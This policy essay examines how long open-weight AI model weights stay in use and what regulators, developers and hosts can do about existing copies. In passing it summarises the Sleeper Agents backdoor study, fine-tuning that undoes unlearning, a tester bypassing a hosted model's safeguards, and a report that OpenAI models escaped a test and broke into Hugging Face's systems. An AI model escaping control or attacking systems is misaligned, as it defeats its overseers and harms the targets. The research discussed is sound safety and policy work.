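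| Software | Earlier share | Later share | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, share of websites | 28.5% (early 2011) | 4.9% (April 2018) | 2.9 years |
| Windows XP, share of desktop computers | 27.7% (March 2014) | 7.0% (April 2017) | 1.6 years |
| Windows 10, share of Windows computers | 61% (October 2024) | 42% (October 2025) | 1.8 years |

All three declines happened while the software still worked, in large part because people replaced old computers and websites. A supplier with an update channel can disable the remaining copies if it is willing to annoy the people still using them. Ending support alone does little to prevent misuse, because an unpatched copy of Windows becomes more dangerous to its owner but remains almost as useful to somebody who wants to use it for an attack.

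### What weights need in order to run

A file of model weights does nothing by itself. Inference software has to load the numbers, combine them in the right order and pass the arithmetic through a driver to a chip. A change to the software, the driver or the chip can stop an old file from working.

In August 2023, the developers of llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, replaced its GGML file format with GGUF. New versions of the program would not open the old files, but the developers supplied a conversion script. Users could also download many models again in the new format or keep using an old version of the program. KoboldCpp, which is based on the same code, continued to read both formats.

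Such breakage is usually easy to repair because weights are only lists of numbers, and the instructions for using them are short and public. In July 2023 the programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote a program of about 700 lines that runs Meta's Llama 2 models. The program is in C, which almost any computer can run. The company EXO Labs later adapted the program to run a tiny model on a Pentium II computer with Windows 98.

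Hardware changes mostly make old chips obsolete, not old weights. In August 2025 Nvidia's main programming software, CUDA, dropped support for graphics chips designed before 2018. Owners of those chips have to keep using older software, but anyone with a newer chip can run the old weights faster than before.

Old installations also keep running when nobody looks after them. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily from February 2025 to February 2026 for computers on which Ollama, another free program for running models, was open to outsiders. They found 10,473 on the first day and 16,059 on the last. They found Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, on 360 of the 362 days with data.

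The most common version of Ollama over the year dated from 2024. Xu and colleagues also followed computers running versions with one of five known security flaws, and at most 2.9 percent had upgraded by the end. Between 30 and 65 percent had disappeared from the scans, though some of these may only have changed network address or been put behind a firewall. Some of the computers may have been decoys set up to attract attackers, since the most common version was the last one with a well-known flaw, but releasing newer versions had clearly not retired the old software.

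### How fast people move to newer models

Old models still look popular when measured by downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 13 of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face date from 2022 and none from 2026. One small model used for search had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months.

Much of the downloading of old models is automatic. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that outdated software keeps fetching models from before 2023 that hardly anyone uses. The developers of vLLM, a popular inference program, had an automated test that repeatedly downloaded the same small Meta model. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. That removes most of the automatic traffic, but it also removes every old model, so the filtered data can't show how use declines with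 age. Downloads can also understate use, because a company may download a model once and run it for years.

Token shares are a better measure. A token is a word or part of a word, and OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, records how many tokens each one handles. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, used its monthly data on the ten busiest open-weight models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 handled 75.6 percent of the tokens in June 2025 and 31.1 percent in January 2026. Over those seven months the monthly rate of decline was

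λ = ln(75.6 / 31.1) / 7 ≈ 0.127

which gives a half-life of 0.693/0.127, or about five and a half months.

This half-life is a rough estimate. The January figure may include newer DeepSeek models, in which case V3 and R1 declined faster. Longpre and colleagues also warn that OpenRouter has a limited user base and over-represents models that are hard to reach elsewhere. But *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in 6.1 billion requests to another hosting platform. DeepSeek-R1 and a March 2025 version of V3 dominated that platform's traffic in spring 2025, then lost share to newer models, including DeepSeek's own V3.2.

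The share of OpenRouter tokens going to Meta's Llama models fell even faster, from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August, though zero means only that no Llama model was among the ten busiest. Developers who build on existing models left Llama more slowly. Llama's share of new derivatives (modified versions of a published model) fell from 44 percent in August 2024 to 11 percent in February 2026, a half-life of nine months. Most of that fall came early. Lambert and Brand found that the share then held at around 10 percent for almost a year, which a single half-life fitted to the early decline would not have predicted.

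Scientists keep using models for longer, but that period is shrinking. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, studied more than 108,000 papers that cited 62 language models and separated those that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Models released in 2019 reached peak use after 4.0 years, and those released in 2023 after 1.5 years. The time a model spent above half its peak use fell by 23 percent with each later release year. At that rate, a 2023 model lasts about a third as long as a 2019 one, although the estimate for 2023 rests on only three years of data.

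Hugging Face (2026) reports in its review of the field that engagement with an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. This mostly measures attention rather than use, because a company that has built a product on a model has no reason to keep discussing it online.

### Preference is not availability

The DeepSeek half-life of five and a half months measures how quickly users moved to something else, whereas the 154-year half-life estimated for registered American machine guns measures how quickly guns are destroyed or otherwise leave the register. R1 had 24.8 million recorded downloads by May 2026, and the fall in its token share did not delete any of those copies. If every newer model became unavailable, people could go back to R1 the same day.

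People can use a model more even as its share of total use falls. If total tokens grew more than 2.4-fold between June 2025 and January 2026, DeepSeek's models processed more tokens at the end of that period than at the start, even though their share fell.

Unlike users of a hosted model, researchers can run archived open weights indefinitely, as Trišović points out. This helps science because others can repeat an old experiment, but it also lets people with harmful purposes keep using the weights.

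### Who leaves first

Attrition of this kind probably removes casual users first, since someone who wants help with an email will use whatever model is newest or cheapest. People who have adapted an older model to a particular purpose, or who want one that nobody monitors, have more reason to keep using it.

There is some evidence for this among ordinary customers. *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, an analysis of OpenRouter data by the venture capital firm a16z, describes a group of early users who stay with a model that suits them, while later users move on to the next one. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found old and new versions of open models in use side by side, but its data are a snapshot, so they can't show how long anyone stays. Neither source measures malicious users, who have good reason to run models on their own machines.

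An average can mislead when some users stay much longer than others. Suppose a model has 950 casual users, whose number halves every five and a half months, and 50 determined ones, whose number halves every ten years. After three years, about 10 casual users and 41 determined ones remain. Total use has fallen by 95 percent, but the determined group has shrunk by less than a fifth and now makes up four-fifths of the users.

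Determined misusers also like better tools, so many will switch to newer open-weight models. That reduces use of the old weights without making anyone safer. The old weights matter most if newer models are harder to misuse, because misusers will then go back to the older ones that still work. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Hosted image generators can refuse such requests, so people who make this material have a strong reason to keep their own copies of open-weight ones.

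Old models lose users quickly because developers keep releasing better ones, so a ban on new open-weight models would slow that attrition from its 2025 rate. Stricter standards for new cars have a similar effect in Stavins's model, where they keep old cars on the road longer. A ban could still be worthwhile, because old weights in wide use may do less harm than new weights with much greater abilities.

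Old weights can also become more useful with age. As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford to run large models, and quantisation, which stores each number in fewer bits, reduces the memory they need. Better agent software can help the same model complete more tasks. In 2024, SWE-agent, a Princeton system that gives models tools for searching and editing code, raised the share of real software problems GPT-4 Turbo solved on a standard test from 1.3 to 12.5 percent. GPT-4 Turbo was a hosted model, but anyone can build similar tools around open weights. Further training, or fine-tuning, can add skills, and a search tool can supply facts more recent than the model's training data.

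### Weights that expire

A developer who wants weights to expire could copy Flash's stop date. The easiest method is a licence that ends on a set date, but it would stop only people who comply with it. The developer could also put a date check in the inference software, but users would avoid it by running the weights in another program. Flash was harder to replace because Adobe kept its code secret, but Ruffle now plays many of the old files.

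A stronger design would encrypt the weights. A protected area of the user's chip would decrypt them only while the developer's server kept granting permission, and the model would stop when permission ended. This could work well for business customers, but they would have something closer to a hosted model than an open-weight one, since they could not freely inspect or retrain it. The design would also have to withstand every capable attacker, because one person who extracted the decrypted weights could publish them for everyone.

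The developer could instead try to train the expiry date into the weights. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper by Anthropic researchers, showed that training can tie a model's behaviour to a date. The trained model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and often inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, so a developer might be able to make a model refuse all work after a chosen year. But the model gets the date only from its prompt, so a user can type an earlier one or leave it out.

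### Weights that resist modification

Other researchers try to stop people from retraining a model for harmful purposes. One approach, called unlearning, suppresses dangerous knowledge after the main training has finished. It has held up badly in tests because the knowledge often seems to remain in the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can bring it back.

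Leaving the knowledge out from the start works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in one version a second program reviewed some of them to keep the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training, and the models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks.

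The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, whereas people have undone earlier defences within a few hundred steps. This is an improvement, but the attack still used far less data than the original training, which took 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many.

Filtering also failed to stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A method that disrupts the models' internal processing of harmful topics helped, but no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. An attacker would still need to find the right documents, so filtering probably offers the most protection against people who don't know what to look for.

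Filtering training data works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out specialised material on pathogens with little effect on most users. Hacking is much harder to filter out, because a model that writes and repairs software well has learned most of what it needs to attack software. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about the commercial value of coding skills. Filtering would therefore have done little to stop GLM 5.3 from turning Firefox's security fixes into attacks, unless its developer had been willing to release a model that was much worse at programming.

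None of these methods affects weights that people have already downloaded. Adobe could add a stop date to Flash because most copies regularly checked its servers for updates. A file of weights doesn't check for updates, so its holder decides whether to replace it. If a developer publishes a filtered version of an old model, anyone who wants the missing knowledge can keep the original. Filtering a new model helps only with dangerous abilities that no published model already has, so developers have to do it before the first release.

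## What governments and companies have done about published model weights

On the evening of 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two hosted models Anthropic had launched three days earlier. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, as Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

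The government acted because a tester, reportedly Amazon, had got around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this made a working cyberweapon possible. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce probably relied on its power to require one company, by letter, to get an export licence, but using a model on someone else's server has not traditionally counted as an export. By 1 July the government had reversed the order, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026).

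The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could run the model on its own hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this a response to the order, but Z.ai can't have trained a model overnight, so the order affected at most the timing and marketing of the release. No government could have switched off GLM-5.2 in the same way, because people who have downloaded the weights don't need the developer's servers.

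### Older models under European and American rules

The European Union has grandfathered older models for a limited time. Under *Article 111* of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of newer models have had to comply from the start. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It changed the transition rules for high-risk systems and gave providers of older systems that generate text, images or sound until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial. It did not change the 2027 deadline for general-purpose models.

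DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, therefore gets the later deadline. OpenAI published its open-weight models on 5 August 2025 and missed the cut-off by three days. The delay may matter little in practice, because if DeepSeek's V3 and R1 kept losing users at their 2025 rate, their share of use in August 2027 would be about 4 percent of its June 2025 level.

The Act's duties fall on the provider, so someone who only keeps a copy of R1 has no duties under it. The European Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or even recall a model. A company that hosts its model can do that quickly, but one that has published the weights can do little more than delete its own download page.

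The United States never reached a deadline. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and some model weights. The control on weights covered only closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The rule also specified that its security conditions for approved data centres would not "prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code", according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

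A company that needed a licence to send its weights to one customer abroad could thus have made them available in every country without one by publishing them. Phil Karn met a similar inconsistency in 1994, when he could export encryption code in a book but not on a disk. The exemption made some sense, since few companies would give away an expensive model just to avoid a licence application.

Commerce announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. A year later Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). Commerce rescinded it on 19 November 2026 and deleted the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American export law now has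 no general control on weights, published or not, though Commerce could presumably still write to a single company as it did in June.

### What happened when publishers withdrew a model

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and took the weights down about a day later. They said they had forgotten to test the models for toxic output, which Microsoft required before a release. People who had already downloaded the files soon reposted them on Hugging Face. Microsoft had used a permissive licence, so it had little legal basis for objecting. Commercial services kept offering the largest version long afterwards. The episode probably did little harm, because the researchers had built WizardLM-2 on models that anyone could already download.

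Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, made a much larger withdrawal in May 2025. After pressure from payment companies, it banned models designed to imitate real people. Users had made fake pornography with many of these models. Users organised an archive, and in July the news site 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face. The ban still made the models harder to find for people who didn't know about the archive.

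Google's withdrawal of Gemma that autumn was narrower. Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had generated a false rape allegation against her, and Google removed it from AI Studio, a website where anyone could try it. Google said that Gemma was a tool for developers and not a source of facts. It left the weights available for download, so the removal affected people who had used Gemma through the website. Those users were the most likely to mistake its false statements for facts.

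### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which ranked close to the best American models on several indexes, and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. During those 11 days, only Moonshot and the Chinese government had the power to prevent the release.

American officials responded with threats. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were options, as Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). The Entity List names foreign organisations to which companies may not export American goods or technology without a licence.

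Officials alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. Fable 5 had gone on sale only five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought this was too little time for Fable 5 to have made a difference, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The timing doesn't rule out distillation from earlier models.

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes one measure the administration considered, a possible executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Officials also floated emergency powers over commercial dealings with Chinese developers, a ban on the models in government systems, and warning letters from financial regulators. Entity listing was a poor fit because it restricts what Moonshot can buy from American suppliers. That could slow Moonshot's next model, but it does not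 stop Americans from downloading the one it has already published.

On 24 July, 179 companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and more than 50 others, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, signed later. The signatories conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they opposed a ban, arguing that open weights let small companies build on advanced models, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and give security teams tools as good as the attackers'.

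Anthropic did not sign, but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights. It argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. It wanted tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It doubted the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, fearing that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years to prepare.

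Most of the companies had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, which cheap open ones undercut, while Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft rents out the servers that people use to run open weights. None of them is a neutral judge of how dangerous open weights are, though that isn't a reason to dismiss their arguments.

The Chinese government was reportedly considering export controls on its own companies' most advanced weights. Such controls would do far more to stop new releases than any US measure could, because the leading open-weight developers are Chinese.

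As of mid-October the United States had not put Moonshot or its rivals on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic had tightened its own defences, and said it had cut by 90 to 99 percent the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract. No general ban on hosting or running Chinese models appears to have followed by early December. In late November The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that Chinese developers were in serious difficulty because of a new American chip rule and their American rivals' measures against distillation, both of which affect future models.

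### Removing models from government systems

Congress has acted on existing copies only where the government holds them. The defence budget law of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. This is feasible because the Pentagon can search its own computers and discipline staff who disobey.

The Senate's draft of the next defence bill would extend the Pentagon's ban to models from ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba. It would also cover "derivative models" made from these by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. A House bill introduced on 1 October, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from buying software built on such models.

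Contractors might find the rule on derivatives hard to follow. A software company may use a small model fine-tuned from another model that was distilled from Alibaba's Qwen. Unless each developer recorded where its model came from, the company may not know that it is breaking the rule. Cautious contractors will probably avoid any model of uncertain origin, so the bill could reduce the use of such models well beyond the Pentagon.

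Supporters of restrictions often compare Chinese models to the Huawei telephone equipment that Congress paid rural networks to replace. Congress first provided $1.9 billion for that programme, then had to add another $3 billion, and the work remains unfinished after six years. Deleting a model from a government server costs much less than replacing a radio mast, but it is easier to reverse, because an employee can download the model again in an afternoon.

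### Would a ban on superintelligence reach existing copies?

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligent AI to include any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so.

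Those four words matter most for open weights, which anyone can modify. If a developer trains a model to hide a dangerous ability and a user can restore it by fine-tuning on 100 examples, the model would probably count as easily modified. An unchanged file could even become illegal, since better agent software sometimes makes an old model much more capable, and its holders might not know. Whether any published model already qualifies depends on how a regulator reads "easily" and "broad range".

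Even if a model did qualify, keeping a copy would probably be legal, because the summary mentions developing and deploying such systems but not possessing them. Running the model as a service would presumably count as deploying it, but leaving the file on a disk would not. The bill would also create a federal agency to supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, and that agency might be able to order a known holder to delete a copy. The summary does not mention a duty to declare copies, or an amnesty or deadline for deleting them. The maximum penalty of 20 years in prison would frighten most companies, but prosecutors would first have to find out who had the file. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

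Draft treaties concentrate on training and chips. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a proposed agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations but keep current, safe AI applications available, in effect grandfathering most existing weights. It would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

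That limit would cover most fast use of the largest open models. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so Kimi K3's 2.8-terabyte file needs at least 35 of them. Compressed to half that size, it needs 18, which is still above the limit. But someone could run it slowly from the ordinary memory of a large server, and many smaller models fit on a single chip. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, which governments have signed, has no provision on copies of weights.

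### Hosts, repositories, chips and payments

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers have lost control of their weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Governments could try four kinds of control on what the weights depend on.

| Control on | Users it would reach | Users it would miss |
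|---|---|---|
| Companies that host models | Businesses and casual users who pay to use an open model online | People with their own hardware, a foreign host, or a rented server whose owner can't see what it runs |
| Repositories such as Hugging Face | People who want an easy download, and software that fetches models automatically | People who already have the file or get it through file-sharing |
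| AI chips | Developers of new large models, and anyone running the largest ones at speed | Users of small models, and owners of chips already sold |
| Payment services | Sites that sell subscriptions or access | People who share files free, pay in cryptocurrency or run models privately |

Controls on hosts would affect the most users of a model like K3, because few people own the 35 H100s needed to run it and most rely on a hosting company. Moonshot already uses this reliance to make money. Its licence lets people download K3 for free but requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. A government could use the same reliance to improve safety by requiring hosts to investigate reports of misuse and close the accounts involved.

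Blanket liability for hosting Chinese models would be a poor substitute. It would push out hospitals and software companies along with criminals, and some of them would move to foreign hosts that cooperate less with American police. It would also not cover American open models, which can be misused in the same way. A duty to act on misuse would let honest customers keep using the models, although a host that only rents out bare servers would have trouble detecting misuse.

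Repositories are easier to control because there are few large ones, but the WizardLM-2 and Civitai cases show how quickly users repost what a site removes. Removal would work better if the main repositories shared fingerprints of banned files and blocked new uploads that matched. A fingerprint of the exact file no longer matches if someone changes a single number in it, so the repositories would need software that recognises near-copies.

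Chip controls are the most developed of the four. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad when they could not import the chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or risk losing access to future exports.

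The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, enough to hold 21 copies of K3. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing abroad to run K3. The rule should serve its main purpose, which is to make K3's successor harder to train. It doesn't restrict customers from most other countries.

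Payment companies can act faster than regulators, as they did with Civitai. But they cut off customers to protect their own reputations, often without explanation or a chance to appeal. They also have little leverage over weights that volunteers share for free, for example through BitTorrent, because there are no payments to block.

None of these controls would stop a determined group that has its own chips and already has a copy of the weights. Against such a group, governments have to protect the targets, for instance by patching software and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

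### Speech, competition, research and sovereignty

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Even so, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include free-speech safeguards. Based on the Bernstein encryption case, these could include a deadline for licensing decisions and a right to challenge a refusal in court. The government could argue that weights are closer to the "purely functional code" that the Third Circuit placed outside the First Amendment in the New Jersey gun-file case. People can't read billions of numbers as they read a program, though researchers do publish weights to communicate their findings.

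A ban on downloads would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than a rule for hosts. The main US emergency-powers law bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials", and judges relied on that limit in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether model weights qualify. Sharma thinks Congress has restricted only the government's own use because of doubts about whether a download ban would be legal.

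Dean Ball of OpenAI has argued that open weights threaten the investment needed to build leading models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that customers will keep paying for the best models if they value them, and that if they switch to free ones, the better models weren't worth the price. But this overlooks timing, because a developer whose product customers value highly may still have only six months to recover its training costs before a free model catches up. That could reduce investment, which would slow the development of both useful and dangerous abilities. This risk is a reason to enforce contracts against distillation, but a weak reason to forbid companies to give away their own models.

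Researchers and small organisations would lose the most from a ban on open models. Just Security points out that most universities, start-ups and governments can never afford to train a leading model, and that shutting down American open models would send them to Chinese ones. A second Just Security article warns that export controls would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access. Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that this is no reason to exempt open models from the safety rules that apply to closed ones. A testing requirement limited to the most capable models would spare nearly all academic work. Testing would have to happen before release, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

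Security teams are among those who need open models. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

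*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this trade-off. If a developer withholds a model, the share of a group that still has no substitute shrinks at a constant yearly rate, as a stock does under attrition. The baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 39 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of defenders would still have no substitute, so withholding would delay a larger share of defenders. But it would also delay nearly all opportunistic attackers, who have no other way to get such a model. The rates are assumptions, and the best policy ranges from strict control to unrestricted release depending on the values chosen. Hosted providers could reduce the harm to defenders by giving verified security teams access with fewer safeguards.

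The June order gave governments outside the United States and China a reason to use open weights, because a ministry can lose access to a hosted American model overnight but can keep a model it has downloaded. Malaysian officials have described Chinese open models as "something you can control". Sharma argues that this control covers only the file. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Countries also depend on the supplier for each improved version, and China may stop exporting them. They can reduce that risk by building on both American and Chinese models, as south-east Asia's main regional projects have done.
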